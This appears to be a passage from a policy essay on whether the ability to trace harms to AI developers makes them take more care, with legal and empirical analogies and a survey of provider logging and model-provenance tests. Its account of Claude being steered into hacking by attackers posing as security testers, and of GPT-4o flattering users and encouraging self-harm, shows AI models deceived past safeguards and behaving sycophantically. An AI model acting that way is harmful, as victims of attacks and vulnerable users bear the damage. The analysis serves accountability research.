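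Other features of the laws make it hard to attribute the reduction to reputation. Someone who gets a notice can freeze her credit, which prevents theft without any effort by the firm. Sending the notices costs the firm money even if no customer leaves. Many of the laws, including California's, also exempt encrypted data, so a firm can avoid having to send notices by encrypting its files. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes a later article's objection that researchers have treated the laws as all alike, although some let customers sue and others require firms to notify regulators as well. An average across all the laws may understate the effect of those with better enforcement.

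### The gun shop at the top of the list

Gun crime resembles the ransomware attack on the parts firm more than pollution or data breaches do, because a criminal uses the product to harm a stranger. But unlike malicious code, a gun normally carries a serial number. When police recover a gun, the federal firearms agency (ATF) can identify its first retail buyer by asking the manufacturer, wholesaler and dealer in turn whom they sold it to. If a dealer's guns often turn up at crime scenes within months of being sold, the dealer may be selling to straw buyers, who buy guns for people who can't legally buy them.

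In 1999 one such dealer, Badger Guns & Ammo near Milwaukee, stopped selling small, cheap handguns after news reports that more guns used in crimes were traced to it than to any other dealer in the country. Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2006), in *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices on the Supply of Guns to Criminals*, found that police then recovered 73% fewer of the shop's recently sold guns from criminals. The number of new guns from all dealers reaching Milwaukee's criminals fell by 44%, so other shops evidently didn't make up for all the lost sales.

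Four years later, Congress made such lists much harder to compile by passing the Tiahrt Amendment, a budget provision that stopped ATF from releasing trace data to the public. Police could still trace guns for their own investigations, and ATF still knew which dealers had the most traces, but the shop no longer had to fear another headline. *Temporal Association Between Federal Gun Laws and the Diversion of Guns to Criminals in Milwaukee* (Webster, Vernick and colleagues, 2012) found that the number of the shop's guns reaching criminals soon after sale then rose by 203%.

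These changes are striking, and coincidence is less likely because the second reversed the first. But they come from a single shop that had drawn attention because its record was so bad, and that record might have improved somewhat anyway. Other changes that helped careless dealers also came at around the same time as the restriction on trace data. Within a year, for instance, Congress had ordered the FBI to destroy its records of approved gun sales within 24 hours, which made straw buying harder to detect.

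The shop's case also can't show the effect of reputation alone. American cities had begun suing gun makers and dealers in 1998, and trace data were among their best evidence. A dealer at the top of the national list in 1999 had reason to expect a lawsuit as well as bad press. Hiding the data, starting in 2003, reduced both risks, and later versions of the amendment also barred their use as evidence in most civil suits.

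In 2005 Congress went further with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes others commit with their products. A dealer can still be liable in some circumstances, such as knowingly breaking the law on gun sales. In 2015 a jury ordered the Milwaukee shop's successor to pay nearly $6m to two police officers whom a teenager had shot with a pistol that a straw buyer bought there. The immunity is hard to use as a test of what happens when a seller is easy to trace but hard to sue, because it applied to the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected group of American dealers for comparison. It also came only two years after the first limits on trace data.

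The exceptions allowed another test in 2006, when New York City sued 27 dealers in other states. The city had used trace data to pick them out and had sent undercover buyers to their shops. Most settled and agreed to let a court-appointed monitor supervise their sales. Webster and Vernick (2013), in *Spurring Responsible Firearms Sales Practices Through Litigation*, studied ten of them and found that the chance of one of their guns turning up in a New York crime fell by more than 80%. The monitoring may have contributed as much to this drop as the threat of damages, but the dealers accepted it only because the city could take them to court.

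### Comparing visibility with payment

The table sets the main estimates side by side.

| What changed | What researchers measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Parents no longer liable for most subsidiaries' cleanups (Akey and Appel) | Process changes that prevent pollution | down 16–35% |
| | Ground pollution | up 5–9%, but unclear with a Poisson model |
| Drillers had to post a bond (Boomhower) | Abandoned wells per lease | down 65% |
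| | Violations of water rules | down 25% |
| | Blowouts | down 51–69% |
| Firms had to disclose data breaches (Romanosky and colleagues) | Identity theft caused by breaches | down 6% |
| News reports named a gun dealer (Webster and colleagues) | The dealer's new guns reaching criminals | down 73% |
| Congress restricted trace data (Webster and colleagues) | The dealer's new guns reaching criminals | up 203% |

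These percentages are a poor basis for ranking visibility against payment, because they measure different outcomes and the laws changed producers' incentives by different amounts. *Bestfoods* mattered only to a parent company whose subsidiary might have a contaminated site and too little money to clean it up. The Texas bond made thousands of small drillers face costs they could previously leave to the state, so we would expect a larger response. The gun figures describe one extreme dealer, while the breach figure averages over every firm that holds personal data, including many that were already careful.

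The theory also gives no reason to expect either identification or payment to matter more in general, because raising the chance of being identified or the amount paid does more when the other is high. In Texas, the state already knew who owned the wells, so payment was the thing worth changing. But if someone's stolen data could have come from any of several firms, making each firm liable for its breaches wouldn't help her much until she could show which firm's data the thief had used.

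The studies provide more evidence on whether reputational pressure is enough by itself. The shielded factories still appeared in the EPA's public inventory after 1998, yet they cut back on preventing pollution. Small Texas drillers abandoned wells even though their names were on every licence. Neither group sold much to people who would have cared, since a refinery pays the same for oil whether or not the driller plugs its old wells. Most of the UN's methane alerts, which also name a source without imposing a penalty, have gone unanswered. Even breach notices, which go directly to a firm's own customers, the people best placed to punish it, had only a small measured effect.

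Gun buyers have less reason than bank customers to punish a careless seller, because the people who get shot are mostly strangers to them. A straw buyer might choose a shop because it is known for not asking questions. If criminals misuse an AI model, its other customers would probably also have little reason to punish the developer, since they lose nothing when the model helps somebody attack a parts firm. The Milwaukee dealer's retreat in 1999 is therefore the most encouraging evidence that publicity can work in a case of criminal misuse, but it happened while cities were suing the gun industry and before Congress barred most of those suits.

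## Can better tracing lead producers to hide evidence instead of preventing harm?

Congress hid the gun trace data in 2003, so dealers didn't have to hide it themselves. Other producers can hide evidence by shredding documents, not writing things down, or skipping tests that would reveal a danger. Some ships hide oil discharges by waiting until nightfall. Better tracing gives producers more reason to take care, but it also gives them more reason to hide evidence, and the incentive to hide can be stronger when they control the evidence.

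### Paying for care or paying for concealment

The simplest models assume that investigators determine the tracing probability, q. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, instead lets offenders spend money to lower it, and finds that the highest possible fine is then not always the best one. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues more generally that a higher penalty discourages violations but also leads those who still commit them to spend more on covering them up.

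The producer in the earlier worked example shows how this can happen. Its precautions cost $400,000 and cut the chance of a $10m harm from 10% to 4%. Liability is strict, and the producer can pay whatever it owes. Suppose it can also spend $550,000 on destroying records, which makes harm harder to trace to it. The table gives its expected total cost for each choice, in thousands of dollars.

| Damages | q if it keeps records | q if it destroys them | Neither | Care only | Concealment only | Both | Cheapest |
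|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 80% | 20% | 800 | 720 | 750 | 1,030 | care |
| $20m | 80% | 20% | 1,600 | 1,040 | 950 | 1,110 | concealment |
| $40m | 80% | 20% | 3,200 | 1,680 | 1,350 | 1,270 | both |
| $10m | 95% | 20% | 950 | 780 | 750 | 1,030 | concealment |
| $10m | 95% | 40% | 950 | 780 | 950 | 1,110 | care |

Doubling the damages leads the producer to drop its precautions and start shredding evidence. The cost to society, including the harm, rises from $800,000 to $1.55m. When the damages double again, the producer resumes its precautions but keeps shredding.

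Better tracing can backfire in the same way. In the fourth row, investigators have become better at tracing producers that keep records but not those that destroy them, so the producer switches to destroying its records. In the last row, the new methods also work on producers that destroy records, so care is again the cheapest choice.

The switch away from care happens here because liability is strict. Under negligence, a careful producer owes nothing and so has nothing to hide. Care would cost it $400,000 in every row, less than any of the alternatives. Sanchirico similarly argues that a higher penalty makes violations somewhat more expensive, even after offenders adjust how much they hide. But the result under negligence assumes that the careful producer can convince a court that it was careful, which requires records.

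One remedy is to punish concealment. Stanley (1995) proposes penalties that rise with the amount of concealment, if courts can determine that amount cheaply. Sanchirico is doubtful, because people also cover up their cover-ups. The bank Morgan Stanley, for example, stonewalled when a court ordered it to produce emails in a fraud case, then stonewalled again when ordered to produce documents about the stonewalling. Tabbach (2010) worries less about concealment, because hiding evidence also burdens offenders, and that burden can partly replace more expensive punishments such as prison. That may be true of burglars, but customers are no safer when a company spends its safety budget on destroying evidence.

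### Choosing not to know

If a company never studies whether its product is harmful, there is no study to subpoena. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argues that American law rewards chemical manufacturers for this kind of ignorance.

The argument concerns diseases such as cancer that appear decades after exposure. To sue, a victim needs scientific research showing that the chemical can cause the disease. Victims can seldom produce this research, and the government tests few chemicals, partly because a single animal study of cancer risk takes it six to eight years. The manufacturer is in a better position to do the research, but if it does none, it will probably never face a successful lawsuit. Research that finds a danger would give plaintiffs their best evidence, and even an exemplary testing programme doesn't reliably protect the manufacturer from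 liability.

In these cases, everybody may know whose solvent the factory used, but q stays low because evidence linking the solvent to the disease is missing. Some of that ignorance is unavoidable, since researchers can't deliberately give people suspected poisons. Wagner criticizes manufacturers for not running tests that they could have run.

The best evidence for the complaint is a comparison in a 1984 National Research Council study, which Wagner cites. Enough data existed to assess, at least partially, the hazards of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, whose makers have to test them by law. For largely unregulated chemicals, the figure was about 10%. Manufacturers evidently did little testing that the law didn't require. It is less clear how much liability contributed, because they had other reasons not to test. Tests cost money, bad results put off customers, and a manager who skips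 a test may have changed jobs long before anyone falls ill. Wagner holds the liability rules only partly responsible.

The argument also applies less to harms that appear quickly, or to rare diseases that point to a single cause, because victims can prove causation without the manufacturer's help. The woman with internal bleeding wouldn't need the chatbot company's research to show what the painkiller did, but somebody whose mental health declined over a year of conversations with a chatbot might need it to show that the chatbot caused the decline.

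### Safety tests as evidence against AI developers

Ramakrishnan makes the same argument about AI. If a developer's tests find dangerous behaviour in its model, the results can help a victim show that the model was capable of causing the harm and that the developer knew this. A developer shown to have known may have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation.

Warnings from employees can do the same. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. A developer with no safety staff could not be accused of overruling them.

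Drug companies have similar reasons to avoid discovering that their products cause harm, but regulators make them run trials. Rules for AI developers are much weaker. Ramakrishnan points out that society depends heavily on them to discover the risks, because they have most of the expertise and the most advanced models. Switching to strict liability wouldn't solve the problem, because evidence that a model caused harm would become even more damaging to its developer, and evidence of carelessness would still tend to increase what juries award.

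But a developer accused of negligence also needs evidence. In its answer to the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI defends itself by saying that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and that the model passed. Ramakrishnan found no case about a model's dangerous behaviour in which the developer argued that the behaviour was impossible to foresee or prevent. The developers instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, which is hard to show without records.

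*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) goes further and argues that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. It bases this partly on research on nuclear operators, in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records could significantly reduce liability. This is encouraging, but it is evidence of what those professionals expect, and a developer's lawyers may expect something else.

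I think the reply works for some test results and not for others. A test that finds nothing wrong helps the defence, and so does one that finds a flaw the developer then fixes. But a developer that finds a serious flaw and releases the model anyway is in a worse legal position than if it had never tested. It therefore has to consider before testing whether it would be willing to fix what it finds. If a fix would delay the launch by six months and the developer knows it won't accept the delay, finding the flaw can only hurt it in court. Liability therefore encourages testing mainly among developers that are prepared to act on the results, and gives those that most need to test a reason not to. A court may treat the failure to test as negligence in itself, which helps, but the victim then has to show what the missing test would have found.

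Regulators can require producers to test their products, as they did for pesticides and drugs, but they also have to use that power. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA could order manufacturers to test other chemicals, yet by 1989 it had received complete data on only six. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law should require AI developers to investigate their risks and empower independent parties to check that they do. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes liability rules that would make companies investigate what they have chosen not to know.

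### Leaving the danger to firms that may not last

A company can also leave the evidence alone and arrange for it to lead to someone else, such as a small contractor that handles the dangerous material. This is easier when the harm is long delayed. If a disease takes 25 years to appear, even perfect records may lead the victim to a contractor that has since closed.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs of this in the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules changed. In a summary of the work, they link the changes to substantial shifts in how quickly small corporations entered risky sectors, and suggest that large firms may have been spinning off hazardous work to protect their assets. But counts of new firms can't show who gave them the work, and small firms may have entered those sectors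 for other reasons.

Later research is more mixed. Alberini and Austin, whose state data linked small firms to more toxic releases under strict liability, add that strict liability did not necessarily increase the number of small firms, which may instead have specialised in riskier processes. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, points out that a contractor with no money takes less care, and the extra accidents may cost the company that hired it more than the company saves by contracting out. Brooks applies this to the oil industry, where companies contracted out less after the *Exxon Valdez* spill increased their liability.

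These findings may not contradict each other. An oil spill is visible within hours, when the contractor and the oil company both still exist and the oil's owner is known. Ringleb and Wiggins studied harms that take decades to appear, which gives a company many more ways to distance itself from the damage. If this difference explains the findings, better tracing should discourage the use of contractors with few assets more for sudden accidents than for diseases that develop slowly, though none of these studies tests that directly.

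### When better evidence deters less

Better evidence can weaken deterrence even when producers don't respond to tracing by hiding or moving the danger, because it changes what the punisher is willing to do.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) show this in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, a model inspired by cyberattacks between states. Several countries might attack a defender. The defender sees imperfect evidence of whether an attack happened and who did it, and wants to retaliate only against the guilty country. Some improvements in its evidence always help, such as fewer false alarms. Two others can backfire:

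- The defender may start to detect more attacks whose source is hard to identify. If it can't separate the good leads from the bad ones, it trusts every accusation less and retaliates less often.
- It may pursue too much certainty. A defender that would have acted on fairly good evidence now gets excellent evidence in some cases and weak evidence in the rest, and lets the rest go.

The second result applies quite directly to product liability, because courts also refuse to act on evidence below a certain strength. Suppose a firm caused 60 of 100 similar injuries, but nobody can tell which 60. Under the threshold rule, the firm is the likely cause of each injury, so it pays for all 100. A new laboratory test sorts the injuries into 40 that the firm caused with 90% probability and 60 that it caused with 40% probability. The firm now pays for only the first 40, of which it caused 36. It used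 to pay for every injury it caused and now pays for only 60% of them, so it has less reason to prevent them. Under proportional liability, the test would have the opposite effect, because the firm's average payment for an injury it caused would rise from 60% of the harm to 70%.

Part of the model fits products less well. If one country becomes more aggressive, it becomes the main suspect for every ambiguous attack. The others then come under less suspicion, so they become more aggressive too. Similarly, a notoriously careless AI developer would get the blame for every anonymous cyberattack, which would let its competitors take less care. Newspapers and customers might well reason that way, but a court is supposed to ask for evidence about the particular attack.

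Courts also differ from states in two ways that should make backfiring less common. Retaliation costs a state money and risks a war, so the state may back down, while a victim who wins a lawsuit gets paid. A legislature can also set the rules for damages in advance, and in the model, a defender deters more attacks if it can commit beforehand to how it will respond.

### Records that a producer cannot easily destroy

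Tracing is most likely to increase care when someone other than the producer makes the records. A meatpacker can't destroy the bacteria in a patient's sample, and an oil company can't delete a satellite image of its methane plume. Such records raise q in the table whether or not the producer hides evidence. Producers can still dispute what the records mean. Wagner (2004) observes that when the stakes are high, companies invest in discrediting public research that suggests they are causing harm.

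Records that the producer holds can work too, if they are hard to get rid of. Sanchirico gives several reasons why they often are. American companies are generally allowed to destroy documents under a routine policy, as long as they have no particular investigation in mind, but employees have more pressing work than shredding. Some companies hire staff or outside auditors to make them comply. An opponent's lawyer alleged that the chipmaker Rambus held an annual "shred day" with pizza, beer and champagne. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen dismissed some of its shredding staff in 2000 to save money, and a year later its accountants for the energy company Enron still had large amounts of paper that they should have destroyed under the firm's policy. A manager who orders a clean-up may also keep copies, in case she needs something to trade with prosecutors.

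A producer is most likely to give up records whose only use is to show what went wrong, and least likely to give up those it needs to run its business. Never creating a record is cheaper in the short run, but people write things down because they forget them. A company that stopped recording its customers' orders would soon lose those customers, whereas a railway can run trains without a thorough file on its last collision. The railway company Union Pacific told its accident investigators that extensive documentation of evidence served no useful purpose.

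## How well can a harm be traced to an AI model behind an API, and to one whose weights are public?

Companies that offer models through an API need to know whom to bill and have their own reasons to watch for abuse, so they usually know which accounts used a model and often keep those accounts' requests for a few weeks. Victims have a good chance of tracing a harm to such a model if they ask the right company in time. The developer of an open-weight model has no record of what happens on other people's computers, so investigators depend on what the user leaves behind. Statistical tests can now identify a running model quite reliably, but they can seldom identify the model that wrote a single piece of code.

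### What a provider's records contain

Suppose the parts firm's attacker had used an online service to write the malicious code. The provider would typically have an email address, payment details, and the time and internet address of each session. It might also have the prompts, the model's answers and a list of any tools the model used, such as a web search. If the provider found the malicious code among its stored answers, the match would identify the model, its developer and the attacker's account.

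The account might be in someone else's name, because criminals steal logins and payment cards. Ramakrishnan notes that providers can make this harder by asking users to verify their age or profession before using certain capabilities. But a false account hides the attacker, not the model, so the harm can still be traced to the developer.

The search works only while the provider still has the answers. The table shows how long two large providers, OpenAI and Anthropic, keep them. It is based on OpenAI's developer documentation and *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and on Anthropic's *API and data retention* and privacy pages.

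| Provider | Data | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API prompts and answers, in logs for detecting abuse | up to 30 days by default |
| OpenAI | The same, for customers with a zero-retention contract | not kept, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |
| Anthropic | Prompts and answers for its most capable models | 30 days, or longer during a safety investigation |
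| Anthropic | Conversations that its safety systems flag | up to 2 years |
| Anthropic | Safety scores for flagged conversations | up to 7 years |

For its other models, Anthropic's documentation says the company doesn't keep API conversations by default. An older Anthropic help article, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, says deleting them can take up to 30 days.

A record kept for thirty days would still exist when the woman with the painkiller fell ill after nine days. But if the parts firm's attacker wrote the code in March and used it in June, the record would be gone by then unless the provider had flagged the conversation. The longest-lasting records are therefore of conversations in which the provider noticed something wrong. If its safeguards missed the danger, the provider will probably delete the record within weeks, even though a victim might well want to sue over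 that failure.

Chatbot conversations are often stored for longer because users can keep them in their accounts, though users can also delete them. When a user deletes a chat in one of Anthropic's business products, the company removes it from storage within 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it. Injured users have good reason to keep conversations that support their lawsuits, while attackers have good reason to delete theirs.

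### Misuse that the provider finds first

A provider can sometimes trace a harm before the victim knows that AI was involved. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in September and spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It closed the accounts it found, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Anthropic could see from its records which targets the attackers had chosen, and that they had got the model to help by telling it they worked for a security firm running legitimate tests.

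The victims would have struggled to trace the attack to the model themselves, because the attackers relied mostly on standard hacking tools, which look much the same on a victim's network whether a person or a model operates them. Without the provider's records, investigators might have identified the group but probably not the model.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then threatened to publish it unless they paid. This resembles the attack on the parts firm, except that Anthropic could see how the criminal was using its agent.

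Such reports show that tracing from a provider's records can work, but not how often it does, because they cover only misuse that a provider detected and chose to publish. Outside researchers complained that the November report contained too little technical detail for them to check it. If a provider finds that its model was used in an attack and stays silent, the victim may never learn whom to sue. A provider can still benefit from publishing, because it shows customers and governments that the provider is watching for abuse.

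### Customers whose conversations the provider can't see

Many businesses don't want an AI company to keep their data. A hospital or bank may have promised its clients that nobody else will store their records. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider deletes each prompt and answer once it has processed the request.

Under these contracts, Anthropic may still keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, while OpenAI receives only an alert giving the type and seriousness of the suspicious activity, with the exception for possible child abuse images. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a system that looks for patterns across a customer's conversations while the conversations stay on computers the customer controls. A court may be able to get the full record from the customer if it is a bank, but the record will probably not survive if the customer is the attacker.

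Competition for these customers puts pressure on providers to retain less data. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that the company dropped the requirement for two of those models after talking to more than 100 business customers, many of which found it difficult to accept. Anthropic's documentation still lists the requirement for both models and their successors, unless the company expressly authorises an exception, so it is unclear how widely the rule applies. These customers presumably want privacy for ordinary reasons, but retaining less data makes harm harder to trace whatever their reasons.

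When a model is sold through a reseller, a victim may have to get evidence from the reseller rather than the developer. For example, businesses can use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and in the versions those companies manage, retained conversations stay in the cloud company's systems.

Products built on an API hide the user in a similar way. If a pharmacy chain's app sends a patient's question to a model, the provider sees a request from the chain, and somebody has to match the provider's record with the chain's to connect it to the patient. Anthropic lets businesses send it profiles of their end customers, which could help, though the profiles don't contain conversations. The agents that some of these businesses build also leave records in several places. When Claude operates a customer's computer, for example, the customer stores the screenshots and files.

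These gaps obscure the user's identity more than the developer's. Even if nobody kept the patient's conversation, the pharmacy chain's contracts and invoices would show whose model it was paying for. The patient would know which developer to pursue, but she would lack proof of what the model had told her and of whether the mistake came from the model or from instructions the chain had added.

The provider also keeps track of altered versions. Ramakrishnan explains that a downstream developer can retrain a closed model through its API without receiving the weights. The provider runs the altered copy on its own computers and can withdraw it, so it can tell which original the copy came from and which customer asked for the changes. This matters because downstream developers are varied. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes them as ranging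 from individuals to large corporations, spread across the world and probably growing in number.

### After the weights are public

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025. People download it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI monitors its API for abuse, but it can't watch what people do with the copies they download.

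People also alter these models and publish the results. Hugging Face hosts over 200,000 text-generation models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. One person may retrain a model, a second may merge it with another model, and a third may put the result online under a new name in a different country.

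If the police arrest the parts firm's attacker and find an exact copy of a published model on the seized computer, they can identify it by comparing the two files, even if the attacker has renamed it. If the model has been altered, they may be able to tell which original it came from without learning who removed its safeguards. If they never find the computer, they have only the malicious code.

Some malicious code names the model it uses. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LameHug, which had a language model write its commands while the malware was running on a victim's computer. The code had to specify where to send its requests, so investigators could see that it used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba through Hugging Face's online service. Hugging Face might have had records of the accounts involved, but Alibaba would not.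 The parts firm's code contains no such name, because the attacker had finished using the model before the attack began.

Users occasionally reveal which model they used. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military had used Meta's open-weight models, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. Researchers had named the model in a published paper, but a criminal is unlikely to do so. Even with the model identified, Özcan and colleagues say, Meta had little power to enforce its licence.

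Ramakrishnan points out that the difficulty of tracing open-weight models gives developers a perverse incentive to publish their weights. Under negligence, the risk that a court will find the decision to publish careless counts against this incentive, but strict liability has no such counterweight. Developers have many other reasons to publish weights, including research and winning users, so the incentive doesn't show that they publish to escape liability.

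### Watermarks and family resemblances

A developer can try to make its model recognisable by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that a detector can find. Some watermarks work by changing how a model chooses its words, and people who run the model themselves can turn them off. Others are part of the weights, so every copy of the model has them, but altering the model can make them undetectable.

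Casper and colleagues examined technical reports and model descriptions for 16 popular open-weight models, six of which make images or videos. None of these documents mentioned any method for tracing the model after release. The developers may have used one without mentioning it, but investigators can't look for a mark they don't know about.

Researchers have also developed tests that need no watermark. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) identifies related models by looking for shared mistakes. The method selects, from 3,000 multiple-choice questions, 40 that the original model consistently gets wrong, favouring wrong answers that an unrelated model seldom gives. It then asks the suspect model these questions with the options in different orders and counts how often its answers match the original's. In one demonstration, a close relative of the original matched it on 39 of the 40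 questions, compared with 10 for an unrelated model.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. With the threshold set so that only 1% of unrelated pairs counted as a match, the test recognised 87.8% of the related pairs, compared with 19.4% for the best of four earlier methods. In a second experiment, which varied the instructions and settings of the suspect models, the test recognised 93.5%. The 1% false alarm rate is uncertain because it represents only about seven of the 672 unrelated pairs in the main experiment.

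A match proves less when more models are under suspicion. Suppose exactly one of the parts firm's dozen candidates is the source of a suspect model. If the investigators test all twelve, they can expect about 0.88 correct matches and 0.11 false ones, so a match is right about 89% of the time. With 100 candidates, they can expect about 0.88 correct matches and 0.99 false ones, so a match is right only 47% of the time. Under the threshold rule, a match among twelve candidates could make a developer pay, but a match among 100 could not without other evidence. Zhang and colleagues warn against attributing a model based on their scores alone.

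The test also needs a running model that investigators can query, and it assumes that nobody has changed the model to defeat the test. It could help an investigator who suspects that an online hacking assistant is a renamed copy of a known model. It can't help the parts firm unless somebody finds the attacker's model.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different test, which produces far fewer false matches but needs information that most developers keep secret. Language models predict text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle the training text, so its order is effectively a long random number. If a suspect model is better at predicting passages that came later in one developer's training order, it almost certainly descends from that developer's model.

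They tried this on just over 40 altered versions of models from two open research families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the chance of an unrelated model showing such a strong pattern was at most one in 100 million. At that error rate, an investigator could compare a suspect model with 200,000 unrelated ones and expect no false matches, whereas a 1% error rate would produce about 2,000. The test was also sensitive enough to suggest that the published description of one widely used Pythia model lists the wrong training data.

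For a victim, the important difference between the tests is who can run them. Zhang and colleagues' test needs detailed output from the original model, which anyone can get if its weights are public. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test needs the order of the training text, which developers may not want to reveal for fear of copyright claims or of helping competitors. A developer could run this test privately to catch a company breaking its licence, but would have less reason to run it for someone trying to prove that its model had helped a criminal. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could reveal the order of only part of the text, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could run the test.

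Both tests identify a model's family but not the person who altered the model. If ten people each remove the safeguards from the same original model, all ten versions may match it.

### When only the text is left

In the parts firm's case, investigators have a piece of code but no model to query. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried two ways of identifying models from text alone.

Their method that needs less computation looks for phrases that the text shares with the developer's training data, and checks whether the matches come mostly from late in training. It requires a lot of text. With 640,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from an unaltered model, there was typically no convincing evidence of a link. With 19 million tokens, chance alone would typically produce a result that strong about 1 time in 4,000, but the evidence was much weaker when the model had gone through further training.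 The method might help a developer estimate how much of the writing on a social network comes from its model, but it can't identify which model wrote a single malicious program.

The other method can work with a few hundred tokens, fewer than many programs contain. It repeats the last part of the model's training several times, with the training text in a different order each time, then checks whether the suspect text is unusually predictable for the original model compared with these near-copies. In trials with 640 tokens of output from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, chance alone would typically produce so strong a result about 1 time in 700, but in a quarter of the trials it would do so more than about 1 time in 17.

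This requires the training data, a suitable intermediate version of the model and a lot of computing power. In small-scale experiments, the method stopped working once someone had retrained the model on about 1% as much text as it originally learned from. The experiments used ordinary prose, so they don't show how well the method would work on malware. It may eventually help in cases like the parts firm's, but for now a victim would need luck and the developer's cooperation.

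### Testing the model after the harm

Open weights have one advantage for a victim who already knows which model was involved. The published file doesn't change, so an expert can download the version that caused the harm and test it years later.

A model served through an API may have changed by the time someone investigates a harm. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then returned to an earlier version after outside testing found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Someone harmed while the update was in use can't test it now unless OpenAI kept a copy and a court orders the company to allow tests. However, returning to the earlier version presumably protected other users, whereas nobody can recall every copy of a faulty open-weight model.

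A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the expert has to ask it repeatedly. If a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of its answers, the expert needs to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that advice at least once. The result would show how the model tends to answer, but not which answer a particular patient received. It could also mislead if the patient's app had used an altered version of the model or added its own instructions.

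Fixed weights are most useful for proving negligence, because an expert can run a safety test that the developer skipped. With an API-served model, the expert can do this only if the provider has kept the same version and grants access to it. Such a test helps only after the model has been identified, and the parts firm doesn't know which model to test.

### Comparing four kinds of harm

Fake images often spread far from the account that made them. A person who finds a fake nude photograph of herself cannot see which prompt or service produced it. The provider may be able to recognise the picture if it added a hidden mark or kept a copy, but people who run an image model themselves can often leave the mark out. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

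Biological misuse could be harder to trace than a cyberattack, because months might pass between the first question to a model and an outbreak. A provider that keeps records for 30 days would have deleted the conversations by then unless it had flagged them, and each question might look harmless on its own. Samples from patients could show which microbe made them ill but not whether its maker had consulted a chatbot. Investigators would probably have to find the person first and then check their computer and accounts for evidence that they had used a model.

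The table rates how well investigators could trace each harm to each of the three parties. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured this directly.

| Harm | How the model is offered | Tracing to the developer | Tracing to the downstream developer | Tracing to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice to a user | API | Good, from the conversation or the app's contract with its supplier | Good, because the victim knows which app she used | Not needed, because the user is the victim |
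| | Open weights | Fair, if the app's owner names the model or investigators can test it | Good for the app's owner, poor for anyone who altered the model earlier | Not needed |
| Fake images | API | Fair, if the image has a mark or the provider kept a copy | Fair, through the provider's customer records | Fair, while account records last |
| | Open weights | Poor, unless a mark survives or police find the model | Poor, because many altered versions circulate | Poor, except through whoever posted the image |
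| Cyberattack | API | Good if the provider detects it, otherwise poor | Fair, if the attacker used a product built on the API | Fair, but the account may be false or stolen |
| | Open weights | Poor, unless the code names the model or police find it | Very poor | Poor, except through ordinary police work |
| Biological misuse | API | Fair if the provider flagged the conversations, otherwise poor | Poor, unless the product's owner kept its own records | Fair if flagged, otherwise through ordinary police work |
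| | Open weights | Very poor, unless police find the model | Very poor | Poor, except through ordinary police work |

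## Do AI developers spend more on safety when harms can be traced to them?

Harm is usually easier to trace to a developer that serves its model through an API than to one that publishes its weights. If traceability leads developers to invest more in safety, we would expect a company to spend more on preventing harm from an API-served model than from an equally capable open-weight one. We would also expect it to spend more on preventing harms that are easy to trace to it, such as bad medical advice, than harms that are hard to trace.

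Developers don't publish what they spend on the safety of each model, so outsiders must judge by the product changes they make and the safety tests they publish. Both are imperfect measures of care, since a company can write a long report about cheap tests or keep the results of expensive ones private. On this evidence, traceable developers have made changes quickly once a harm led to lawsuits or drew in regulators. There is much less evidence that they took more care beforehand.

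### Does liability reward publishing the weights?

If Ramakrishnan is right that developers benefit from publishing their weights when harm is hard to trace, a developer that cares only about what it must pay in damages may publish them, even though this is the riskier way to release a model.

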